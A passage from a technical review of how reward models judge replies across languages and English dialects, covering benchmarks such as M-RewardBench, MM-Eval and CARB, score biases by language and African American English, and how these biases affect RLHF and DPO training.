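A simple calculation shows why a few points of accuracy can matter. Suppose a reward model is right in a fraction $p$ of comparisons. Each right comparison pushes the chat model one step towards the better reply, and each wrong one pushes it one step towards the worse reply. The average push towards the better reply is

$$p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

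The signal ranges from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect reward model. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% reduces it by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6. For Tülu 2.5, the signal is 0.50 in Portuguese and 0.13 in Hindi. By this measure, a chat model would learn about four times as much from Portuguese comparisons as from the same number of Hindi ones.

The formula assumes that every comparison matters equally and that mistakes are random. Mistakes do less harm than it predicts if most are on pairs of nearly equal quality, but they can do more if they follow a pattern. For example, a reward model that wrongly scores long Hindi replies higher will teach the chat model to write long replies in Hindi, and more training will make this worse.

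The formula also assumes that the test pairs resemble the replies in training. The replies in RewardBench come from a mix of sources, but during RLHF a reward model compares replies from a single chat model. Those replies may be much closer in quality, so the reward model's accuracy could be lower in every language.

### Mistakes that an English test can't contain

Some mistakes occur only in multilingual use, so a translated English test leaves them out. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) includes several of them in a test of 18 languages, among them Swahili, Basque and Galician. In one part, GPT-4o inserted words from other languages into good replies. Five classifiers preferred the clean version 71% to 88% of the time, and GPT-4o itself did so only 69% of the time. Chat models do drift between languages during training, as happened with the model that began answering Indian-language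 questions in English. A reward model that often misses stray foreign words would do little to prevent this.

The Chat part of MM-Eval has 444 pairs taken from conversations that people wrote and ranked in seven languages, so the pairs have no translation errors. The best of the 12 models tested got 75% of them right. Across the five main parts, the models scored between 51% and 76%. The best was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier, which scored slightly higher than GPT-4.

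Some safety results were far below chance. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, another classifier, chose the safe reply only 14% of the time. If anything, the design should have made this part easier, because the safe replies, from GPT-4o mini, were more fluent than the unsafe ones, from Google Translate. Son and colleagues report significantly lower accuracy in low-resource languages in this part and in the part on rhymes, alphabetical order and homophones.

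For a further test in 122 languages, Son and colleagues used reading exercises that people had translated. The good reply was a complete exercise, and the bad one mixed a passage, a question and answers from different exercises. They then compared the average score margin between good and bad replies in each language:

$$\mathrm{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\Delta S_{\max}}$$

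$\Delta S_i$ is the margin in language $i$, $\Delta S_{\max}$ is the largest margin in any language, and $N$ is the number of languages. The index is 1 if the margin is the same in every language. The models tended to score good replies lower and bad replies higher in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones, which shrinks the margin even when a model still ranks the two replies correctly.

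### Newer reward models

The average gap on M-RewardBench has narrowed since 2024. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained judge models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with other recent models:

| Model | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.04 | 84.51 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.72 | 88.46 | 1.26 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 91.00 | 88.07 | 2.93 |
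| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.79 | 89.18 | 1.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.30 | 89.05 | 1.25 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.62 | 89.03 | 0.59 |

The gaps are slightly uncertain because the English test includes prompts that Gureja and colleagues removed from the translated one.

R3 and mR3, both trained from Qwen3-14B, give the best evidence here about how training a reward model affects the gap. R3, trained only on English, gained 1.3 points in English and lost 0.4 in the other languages. mR3, trained on multiple languages, gained 1.1 points in English and 0.7 in the others. English-only training therefore widened the gap more than multilingual training did. However, all these changes are small, and the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because R3's version used 4,000 examples and a less resource-intensive training method.

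Classifiers have improved as well. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats all the models in the original M-RewardBench study. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that an older Skywork classifier with 27 billion parameters scored 90.1% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of that test, while GPT-4o scored 80.3%. Classifiers can therefore avoid the large losses of 2024.

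Results are worse in some languages that M-RewardBench leaves out. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, judge whether summaries were faithful to BBC news articles. Its accuracy, adjusted so that guessing gives 50%, was 77.9% in Spanish, 73.0% in Swahili and only 54.7% in Amharic. The articles differ between languages, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. When the researchers had the model score specific criteria and trained a small network on English examples to combine the scores, accuracy rose to 64.7% in Amharic and 85.5% in Spanish, which narrowed the gap between the two by only about 2 points.

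Sha and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying the Subjective*, also report that ordinary reward models perform much worse in a test of 50 low-resource languages. A gap of 1 or 2 points on M-RewardBench shows that recent models judge languages such as Greek and Hindi nearly as well as English, but it shows little about how well they judge low-resource languages such as Amharic.

### The same reply, with a higher score in Greek

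Pairwise accuracy does not measure whether scores are comparable across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) took prompts and replies from RewardBench and M-RewardBench and compared the scores of the same reply in 23 languages, including English. They tested four judge models, which rated replies from 1 to 5, and four classifiers, whose scores they put on a common scale.

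| Language | Average from judge models | Average from classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |

Scores were generally higher in languages with less text on the web. For the classifiers, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of a large web crawl was −0.81.

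Such differences matter when a developer uses one cutoff for all languages. The researchers set the cutoff at the median score and counted the replies above it. In Chat-Hard, the classifiers' acceptance rates differed by an average of 43 percentage points between the highest and lowest languages. In the Safety category, one of the Skywork classifiers accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly. For the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the worse reply, which agreed with the premise, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. The better reply scored higher in both languages.

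Some of the gap between the highest and lowest languages would appear by chance. The researchers used at most 100 replies per language in each category, and they report that about 81% of the variation in scores, after removing each language's average, is common to all languages. Given these figures, and assuming normally distributed scores, chance alone would put the highest and lowest of 23 languages about 12 points apart, far less than the gap of 43 points. But subtracting each language's average from its scores reduced the gap over all four categories from 33.4 points to 11.6, and most of what remained could be noise.

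Zhou and colleagues also say that pairwise accuracy stays above 90%, but in their detailed results only one of the eight models averages above 90% over Chat and Safety. URM Llama 3.1 8B orders 97% of the Chat pairs correctly in English and 56% in Hebrew. Pairwise accuracy can miss a shift in scores, as in the Ukrainian example, but in other cases it reveals a serious problem.

### Were these professional translations?

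Zhou and colleagues say that M-RewardBench was translated entirely by professional human translators. This appears to be a mistake, because the M-RewardBench paper, which they cite as their source, describes using Google Translate followed by human checks and filtering. Son and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also describe the dataset as machine-translated. Zhou and colleagues mention no new translations except those of their instructions to the judge models, so they almost certainly used the Google translations.

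This matters because the replies may not have been identical in content. Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected replies, which are supposed to be bad. Clumsy text would normally lower a score, but a translation that blurs a factual error or softens a harmful instruction could make a bad reply better. This may happen more in languages that Google translates less well, and it might explain why Greek and Hebrew score higher. Using a weaker translator changed pairwise accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but that doesn't show how much translation errors would change the scores. Professional translations of a few hundred replies would be enough to check.

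Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected replies, so their results may not show the generosity towards lower-resource languages that they infer. Son and colleagues scored both good and bad replies, and found that bad ones scored higher and good ones lower. The models in the newer study may likewise be worse at detecting how bad a reply is in Greek, without scoring Greek replies higher in general.

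Two details fit this explanation. Scores vary the most in English and the least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. The classifiers' average score for Greek is also 1.5 above English in Safety and 1.6 in Chat-Hard, the two categories where they gave the English replies low scores, but only 0.5 above in Reasoning and 0.8 in Chat. Scoring the preferred replies in the same way would show whether the models add a bonus, shrink the margin or do both.

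Zhou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty raises scores. They counted a reply as more uncertain when the model underlying each classifier assigned the whole reply a lower probability. Languages with less probable replies got higher scores. Within a single language, though, less probable replies often scored lower in Chat and Chat-Hard, and a reply's language still helped predict its score after controlling for uncertainty. Uncertainty can therefore explain only part of the pattern.

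### When a language bonus cancels out

A bonus for a language need not affect training at all. Suppose that a reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_\ell$$

where $q$ measures quality in the same way in every language and $b_\ell$ is a constant bonus for replies in language $\ell$. If two replies to a prompt are both in Greek, the difference between their scores is

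$$\big(q(x,y_1) + b_{\text{Greek}}\big) - \big(q(x,y_2) + b_{\text{Greek}}\big) = q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)$$

The bonus is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels out when replies are compared and can't change which one wins or by how much. It leaves the ideal RLHF solution unchanged, and GRPO removes it by comparing each score with the group's average. It also doesn't affect which reply a developer keeps after generating several in Greek and choosing the best.

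The bonus doesn't cancel if the replies are in different languages. The ideal RLHF solution then multiplies the odds of a reply in language $m$, relative to one of equal quality in language $\ell$, by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{b_m - b_\ell}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a chat model answers Hindi requests in English 1% of the time, English replies get a bonus of 0.5 over Hindi ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of an English reply then rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, which raises the share of English replies from 1% to 60%. A bonus that seems small next to the range of scores can therefore change the language of most replies.

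Zhou and colleagues always translated the prompt and the reply together, so their results don't show whether this would happen. The bonus they measured may depend on the prompt's language. If so, it cancels out between replies to the same prompt, even when the replies are in different languages.

A bonus for some languages also matters when a developer compares replies to different prompts. If a developer scores replies in many languages and keeps the top tenth for training, languages with a bonus will contribute too many replies, including bad ones. A safety filter with one cutoff for all languages has the same problem. The obvious remedy is a separate cutoff for each language, but this requires the filter to recognize the language. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. With the English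 cutoff, the filter accepted 75% of the replies to the mislabelled prompts instead of the intended 50%.

A smaller margin is more harmful than a constant bonus. If scores in language $\ell$ are $a_\ell\, q(x,y) + b_\ell$, the difference between two replies' scores is $a_\ell$ times the true difference, and $b_\ell$ cancels. In the earlier English and Swahili example, a reward difference of 2 and a $\beta$ of 1 multiplied the odds of the good reply by about 7.4. If the reward model halves the difference in Swahili, the odds are multiplied by only about 2.7. A good reply that started at 10% would end at 23% instead of 45%. Pairwise accuracy would be the same in both languages, because halving a difference doesn't change its sign.

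The training method affects how much of this harm occurs. Many versions of GRPO divide each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every score has shrunk by the same factor $a_\ell$, this division cancels that factor, but it can't restore the correct order if the reward model has also become less accurate.

### Tests of cultural knowledge

A reward model may also judge replies in a language well without knowing much about the people who speak it. Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a test with 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, in ten languages. The prompts cover everyday customs, values, safety and idioms. The reward model must pick the one suitable reply out of four, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

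The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. It scored 83.4% in German, 71.5% in English and 69.9% in Arabic. Many prompts differ between cultures, so these figures don't measure a language gap. It is better to compare models on the same prompts. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier beat Qwen3-235B by 4.4 points in English but trailed it in the other nine languages. Values were the hardest subject, while all the models did well on safety.

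Zhang and colleagues then altered suitable replies about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some changes were substantive, such as replacing collectivism with individualism in a reply about Chinese society. Others should matter less, such as rewording the reply, removing the culture's name or translating the reply into another language. The better models' scores depended mostly on the substance, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the wording, the culture's name and the language. Some drop in score after translation is reasonable, since a user who asks in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese.

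The researchers also kept the prompt in one language and scored translations of the same reply into others, so a bonus for one language would not cancel out. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two classifiers built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias follows the languages in the base model's training text, which would fit other signs that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. They did not test this directly, and the three classifiers differ in more than their base models. Training several base models on identical preference data would be a better test.

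### A good score doesn't guarantee a good chat model

Gureja and colleagues warn that a high score on M-RewardBench may not lead to a better chat model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the SFT version of Tülu 3 with GRPO 17 times, each with a different reward model, and measuring the resulting chat models' cultural knowledge in many languages. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%.

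The comparison favours CARB, because the final tests were also about culture. M-RewardBench might predict grammar or helpfulness better. With only 17 reward models, a result under 10% is compatible with either a moderate relationship or none. Still, Son and colleagues found something similar when they used reward models to choose the best of several replies. Better results went with higher scores on MM-Eval, but not on English-only or machine-translated tests.

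Zhang and colleagues found that the rejected replies in M-RewardBench tend to be longer than the preferred ones, while CARB has no such difference. This may be a weakness of M-RewardBench, because a reward model can score higher or lower depending on whether it favors short or long replies, regardless of how well it understands the language.

Anugraha and colleagues' training runs show how a better test score can fail to carry over. They used two of the judge models from their comparison to choose preference pairs, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on them with DPO, and had GPT-4.1 mini compare its replies with its own. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained model won:

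| Version | English | All 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.1% | 39.1% |
| After DPO with mR3-Qwen3-14B | 57.3% | 45.2% |
| After DPO with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 56.2% | 47.0% |

mR3 had the higher score on M-RewardBench, by 0.15 points, and on MM-Eval, by almost 10. Yet the chat model trained with Nemotron won more often over all 23 languages. With mR3, English gained 8.2 points and the overall average 6.1, so the gap widened by about 2 points. With Nemotron, it narrowed by less than 1. The English win rates have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so neither change is clear evidence of an effect on the gap. On two other tests, of regional knowledge and mathematics, the chat model trained with mR3 did better.

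## Tests of reward models on dialects

Reward models give lower scores to replies that a program has converted from Standard American English into African American English (AAE), even when the user's message is also in AAE. Results are mixed when people wrote the AAE. Changing only the prompt's dialect affects scores less, and whether it raises or lowers them depends on the model and the subject. The tests measure different things, so these results don't contradict each other, and only some of the tests are relevant to what a chat model would learn.

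### RewardBench converted into AAE

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve are classifiers and five are DPO models. The researchers took RewardBench, the English test behind M-RewardBench, and removed the prompts containing code, which left 1,843 prompts. A program then rewrote each prompt and both replies in African American English (AAE), applying ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and then ten rules that respell words to suggest pronunciation.

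Speakers of African American English (AAE) had checked both the grammar rules and the respelling rules in earlier work. Three speakers found each grammar rule acceptable in at least 91.4% of cases. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated the respelled text 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but 3.01 for naturalness.

All 17 models were less accurate on the converted pairs. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. By the 2*p* − 1 formula, the training signal would fall by about a seventh, from 0.56 to 0.48.

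In one pair, the original prompt is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The preferred reply refuses and explains why, while the rejected reply is "1234". The converted prompt is "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and the refusal now includes "It important to respect your partner privacy and security." A DPO model called Matter 7B scored the refusal higher in the original pair and "1234" higher in the converted one. The program had changed much of the refusal but left "1234" as it was, so a reward model that gives converted wording lower scores would penalize only the refusal.

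Mire and colleagues also compared the score of each converted text with the score of the original. They report Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. If they used the standard deviation of the paired differences, and those differences follow a bell curve, the SAE text scores higher in about 69% of pairs when *d* is 0.5 and about 84% when *d* is 1.

In another test, they kept the prompt in AAE and compared an SAE reply with its AAE version. The table gives results for seven of the models. Positive values of *d* mean higher scores for SAE.

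| Reward model | Accuracy on originals | Change after conversion (points) | *d*, converted text | *d*, replies to AAE prompts | *d*, human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 79% | −2 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Eurus 7B | 80% | −4 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 | 0.78 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 88% | −5 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 80% | −7 | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
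| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 82% | −7 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (DPO) | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Average of all 17 | 78% | −4 | 0.68 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

When the prompt was in AAE, every model scored SAE replies higher than AAE replies. The average *d* was 0.57, close to the 0.62 for SAE prompts. If the models had rewarded replies for matching the user's dialect, they would have scored the AAE replies to AAE prompts higher.

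A strong preference for SAE text didn't come with a large loss of accuracy. RM-Mistral had the strongest preference and lost only 2 points, while the four models with the weakest preferences lost 5 to 7. This makes sense because a penalty that is equal for both converted replies cancels out when the reward model compares them. Accuracy falls only if the penalty is larger for the better reply, as in the PIN example, or if the model processes the converted text less well.

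### Dialect or strange spelling?

Some of the converted text is strange enough that a low score would be reasonable. The program changed "information" to "infermation" and "euthanize" to "ufenize". For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", the correct reply became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and a small InternLM2 model scored the wrong answer, 22.5, higher. Dropping "is" leaves two numbers side by side, which makes the answer hard to read in any dialect.

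A program that estimates how much a text resembles AAE, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the converted preferred replies an average of 0.10. The originals scored 0.06, and AAE written by people scored 0.39. The program was trained on tweets, so low scores for formal prose are unsurprising, but the converted replies are still a poor sample of how people write AAE.

Reward models are also sensitive to changes unrelated to dialect. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that accuracy drops sharply, sometimes to well below chance, after small rewrites that preserve the meaning or the ranking of the replies. Mire and colleagues didn't test SAE with a similar amount of misspelling or rewording, so it is unknown how much of the 4-point loss is specific to AAE. In Yang's comparison with damaged text, AAE lowered accuracy more than missing or random characters did, but the comparison tested chat models on solving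 problems, so it doesn't settle the question for reward models.

The labels are also uncertain. Mire and colleagues assumed that the preferred reply stays better after conversion, and checked this only with a limited reading of examples. AAE speakers judging the converted pairs might disagree with some of the original labels, especially where conversion garbled the preferred reply.

### Mixed results on AAE that people wrote

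To check their results on more natural language, Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Most were AAE tweets with SAE translations, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. Six reward models scored the SAE versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference.

The strongest preferences for AAE came from DPO models. The 12 classifiers had almost no overall preference, with an average *d* of 0.02. The texts had no prompts, so the researchers left the prompt empty. Without a prompt, a DPO model's score for a tweet measures only how much training changed the tweet's probability, and DPO does little to teach a model about tweets that aren't responses to anything. It is unclear what a score without a prompt means for either type of model.

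The researchers also correlated reward scores with the same 0-to-1 estimate of how closely a text resembles AAE. On the human-written texts, nine models gave lower scores to texts that looked more like AAE, and eight gave higher scores. (One sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of a negative correlation, but the table's caption explains it correctly.) This comparison is less controlled than the paired one because tweets that look more like AAE may also differ in subject and tone.

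The converted dataset has realistic prompts and replies, but its AAE is unnatural. The AAE in the human-written dataset is natural, but reward models rarely score text in that form. For future work, Mire and colleagues recommend having AAE speakers write prompts and pairs of assistant replies, which would avoid both problems.

### The same answer to two versions of a problem

Yang tested ten newer reward models from three developers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. None of them appears in the earlier study. The materials were the 1,200 ReDial problems, which AAE speakers had rewritten by hand. Each reward model scored the same correct answer twice, once after the SAE problem and once after the AAE version:

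$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{SAE}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

A positive difference means the answer scored higher after the SAE problem. Averaged over the ten models, the difference was 0.43 for algorithm problems, 0.04 for mathematics (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. Cohen's *d* was at most 0.25 on any task, which would mean the favoured dialect scored higher in no more than about 60% of pairs.

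These averages hide larger effects in individual models. The next table converts Yang's test statistics for each model into values of *d*, using all four tasks together:

| Reward model | Average difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the base model | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| QRM Llama 8B | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | 0.03 | 0.06 |
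| Skywork Gemma 27B | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 3B | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the chat model | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Five models favoured the SAE problems, three favoured the AAE problems, and two had no significant preference. Ai2's two models with 8 billion parameters are both from the Llama family, but they leaned towards different dialects. One started from the base model and the other from Meta's chat version, so a reward model's starting point may affect how it treats dialect.

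The results for each task are less certain than Yang's significance tests suggest. Those tests appear to treat the ten models' scores for one problem as ten independent observations, although all ten models scored the same wording. If an AAE rewrite is unclear, several models could give it a lower score for that reason. The averages also give more weight to models whose scores vary over a wider range, and the ranges differ greatly. The difference on algorithm problems would probably remain after correcting for both issues, but the small differences on logic and planning may not.

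Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless" (average *d* = −0.27). This is poor evidence of a preference for dialect, because the two sets also differ in meaning and tone. "Calculate", for example, would be an odd answer regardless of what a reward model has learned about AAE. But the result makes it less likely that reward models penalize every dialect word wherever it appears.

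### Why the results seem to conflict

Mire and colleagues mainly changed the dialect of the reply, while Yang changed the dialect of the prompt. A simple model separates the two effects:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) - c\,A(x) - p\,A(y)$$

Here $q$ is the score without any effect of dialect, and $A$ is 1 for a text in AAE and 0 for a text in SAE. The penalty for an AAE prompt is $c$ and the penalty for an AAE reply is $p$. A negative penalty is a bonus. If the conversion leaves $q$ unchanged, the tests measure the following:

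| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Yang: the same answer after an SAE and an AAE problem | $c$ |
| Mire and colleagues: an SAE and an AAE reply to the same prompt | $p$ |
| Mire and colleagues: original and converted text, if the prompt changes too | $c + p$ |

A large $p$ and a small $c$ of either sign would fit both studies. Yang never compared replies in different dialects, so Yang's results don't contradict the finding that reward models prefer SAE replies.

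The materials could also explain part of the difference. Mire and colleagues used assistant replies converted by rules, on subjects including everyday requests and safety, while Yang used reasoning problems rewritten by hand. Naturalness seems to matter, since the classifiers' preference for SAE almost disappeared on the human-written tweets. But tweets also differ from assistant replies in subject and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate naturalness. Newer reward models may also treat dialect differently from older ones. Testing the same reward models on the same texts, with the dialect of the prompt and reply varied separately, would resolve most of these questions.

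Both studies indicate that reward scores can change with dialect even when the intended meaning stays the same. They don't establish a general penalty for AAE, because the direction of the change depends on the model, the kind of text and whether the dialect is in the prompt or the reply.

For training, the reply penalty $p$ matters more than $c$, which cancels out between replies to the same prompt. The reply penalty affects the comparison only when one reply is in AAE and the other in SAE. Chat models rarely produce such pairs because they hardly ever write AAE unless a user asks for it.

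When a user asks for a reply in AAE, the penalty could matter a lot. Suppose a starting model answers such requests in AAE half the time, the penalty is 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ideal RLHF would multiply the odds of an AAE reply by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, so the share of AAE replies would fall from 50% to 12%. But a reward model might also score the AAE reply higher for following the request.

Neither study reports how often a reward model picks the better of two SAE replies to an AAE prompt, which is the accuracy that matters most to AAE users. Mire and colleagues measured accuracy only after converting the prompt and both replies, and Yang scored only correct answers. A reward model with no dialect penalty could still misinterpret the AAE prompt and score the worse reply higher, and one with a large penalty for AAE replies could rank SAE replies perfectly.

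Judge models may behave differently from these reward models because they often compare two replies at once instead of scoring one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that language models rate AAE tweets lower than SAE tweets even when they rate each tweet separately, and that the bias is stronger when they compare the two directly. When rating tweets separately, the models gave the lowest sophistication score to AAE tweets 2,576 more times than to SAE tweets. A writer's sophistication isn't the same as a reply's helpfulness, but preference data from judge models could contain a larger dialect penalty than tests of these reward models suggest.

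### Other dialects

Yang's word test also covered Indian, Singaporean and Appalachian English, and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican American communities. A program had produced the dialect texts by rule. Negative values again mean that dialect words scored higher than standard ones:

| Dialect | Average *d* over ten reward models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | −0.24 | −0.40 to 0.04 |
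| Appalachian English | −0.14 | −0.45 to 0.06 |
| Chicano English | −0.44 | −0.74 to −0.17 |
| Indian English | −0.03 | −0.24 to 0.57 |
| Singaporean English | −0.40 | −0.71 to −0.19 |

Skywork Gemma 27B has the highest value for Indian English. It strongly preferred standard words to Indian English ones, but its *d* for Singaporean English was −0.52. The objections to the AAE results also apply here, since the words aren't matched in meaning. The table is weak evidence of how these models would score a full reply to someone in Delhi or Singapore.

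A limited search found no tests of reward models on Nigerian English or on dialects of Arabic, German or Bengali. Such tests seem worthwhile because reward models may share the weaknesses that studies have found in other language models.

The most detailed evidence is on Bengali. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) gave 19 open-weight models 400 questions in standard Bengali and nine dialects. Native speakers of each dialect corrected the questions, and the models had to answer in standard Bengali. A judge model compared each answer with the same model's answer to the standard question, and people rechecked its low-confidence judgments. Answers averaged 7.68 out of 10 for questions in the Tangail dialect and 5.44 for Chittagong, which differs much more from the standard. Since all replies were meant to be in standard Bengali, the lower score mainly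 reflects a failure to understand the prompt. A reward model with the same difficulty would be bad at ranking standard Bengali replies to Chittagong users, and a test that measures only the penalty on dialect replies would not detect this.

The gap is smaller in Arabic, where *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports that almost all the models tested answered slightly more questions correctly in a more prestigious dialect than in a less prestigious one. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) examines stereotypes by comparing models' descriptions of speakers. One Llama model associated standard German with words such as "diligent" and dialect with "rush" and "informal". A judge model with that association might mark down a dialect reply as careless, but the study doesn't test how models judge replies.

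### From the reward model to the chat model

The same limited search found no study that measured a reward model's dialect penalty and then trained a chat model on that reward model to test the effect. The penalty may not carry over in full, since the chat model Starling did not reproduce its reward model's ranking of countries in Ryan and colleagues' tests.

The closest experiment comes from Kou and colleagues, who used DPO and so had no separate reward model. They tested adding pairs that favoured dialect replies and, separately, adding 1,000 or 5,000 pairs that favoured a standard reply over the same reply in AAE or Singlish. Adding the pairs that favoured standard replies didn't change how closely the model's replies matched the user's dialect, but matching was already close to zero and could hardly fall further. The test also measured dialect features rather than helpfulness, so it can't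 rule out that the quality of standard replies fell. The result is consistent with the finding that released DPO updates favour British and Australian spelling over AAE and Singlish, while replies to all these users remain mostly standard.

Rewarding a model for using dialect doesn't reliably make it use dialect either. In Painter and colleagues' experiments, GRPO scored highest on the dialect-detecting program that supplied its reward, but in two of the three model families, a separate analysis found the fewest dialect markers in replies after GRPO. The program and the analysis measured different features, so a chat model could score well on one without scoring well on the other.

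Training reward models to be less sensitive to wording may improve the chat models that learn from them. *reWordBench* trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which also made them more robust to other kinds of rewriting. Replies produced by using these reward models for alignment won up to 59% of comparisons with replies produced using an ordinary one. Using AAE and SAE versions of the same reply as the paraphrases would be a direct way to reduce $p$. This would not necessarily help the reward model understand AAE prompts. That would require training pairs with prompts from AAE speakers.

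## Controlled preference training in one language and in many

Preference fine-tuning on English alone usually improves replies in other languages too, but English sometimes improves much more. In a 2024 experiment on 23 languages, English gained 16.5 points more than the others under DPO and only 1.7 points more under reinforcement learning. On questions with known answers, preference training left the gap between English and other languages about the same or narrowed it. In a safety experiment, the gap widened a lot during SFT rather than during RLHF.

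### English preferences tested in 23 languages

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had SFT in 23 languages but no preference fine-tuning. The team took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Two other Cohere models answered each prompt. Command R+ replied in the prompt's language, while Command, which is good mainly at English, replied in English and a program translated its reply. Cohere's reward model then ranked the two replies.

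The researchers trained on English alone, on five languages (English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese) and on all 23 languages, using 50,000 examples each time. A larger set had 10,000 examples in each of the 23 languages. They compared DPO with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the chat model writes two new replies to each prompt and each reply's reward is measured against the other's. Both methods used the same reward model.

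GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's replies with the starting model's on 200 prompts per language. The table shows net wins, the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Method | Training data | English | Average of the other 22 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | English only | 18.5 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 5 languages | 22.0 | 3.9 | 18.1 |
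| DPO | 23 languages, 50,000 examples | 8.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| DPO | 23 languages, 230,000 examples | 26.5 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| RLOO | English only | 9.0 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| RLOO | 5 languages | 25.0 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 50,000 examples | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| RLOO | 23 languages, 230,000 examples | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 |

With 200 prompts, the standard error of the English figure is about 6 points. Three of the four DPO differences are more than twice that, while none of the RLOO differences is clearly above zero.

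Under DPO, English gained 16 points more than the other languages, even with 10,000 examples in every language. The preference pairs may explain this. Outside English, one of the two replies was always a machine translation, and the reward model ranked the translation lower 91% of the time. A model could do well on these pairs just by avoiding text that sounds translated, which wouldn't help on the English pairs. RLOO wouldn't have this problem because it uses the model's own new replies. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for the similar result with English data alone.

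DPO also penalized drift from the starting model more strongly (β = 0.5) than RLOO did (β = 0.01). If a faulty reward model were widening the gap, a lower β should widen it more, but RLOO widened it less than DPO. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

Languages absent from the preference data also improved. After training on five languages, the 18 others gained 3.8 points under DPO and 19.4 under RLOO. By subtraction, the four non-English languages in the RLOO training data gained about 13 points, less than the 18 absent ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Aya 23's earlier training had already covered all 23 languages, so these results don't show what would happen in a language new to the model.

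The next table shows net wins in ten of the languages after training on the largest set. The other 13 languages fall within the same ranges.

| Language | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
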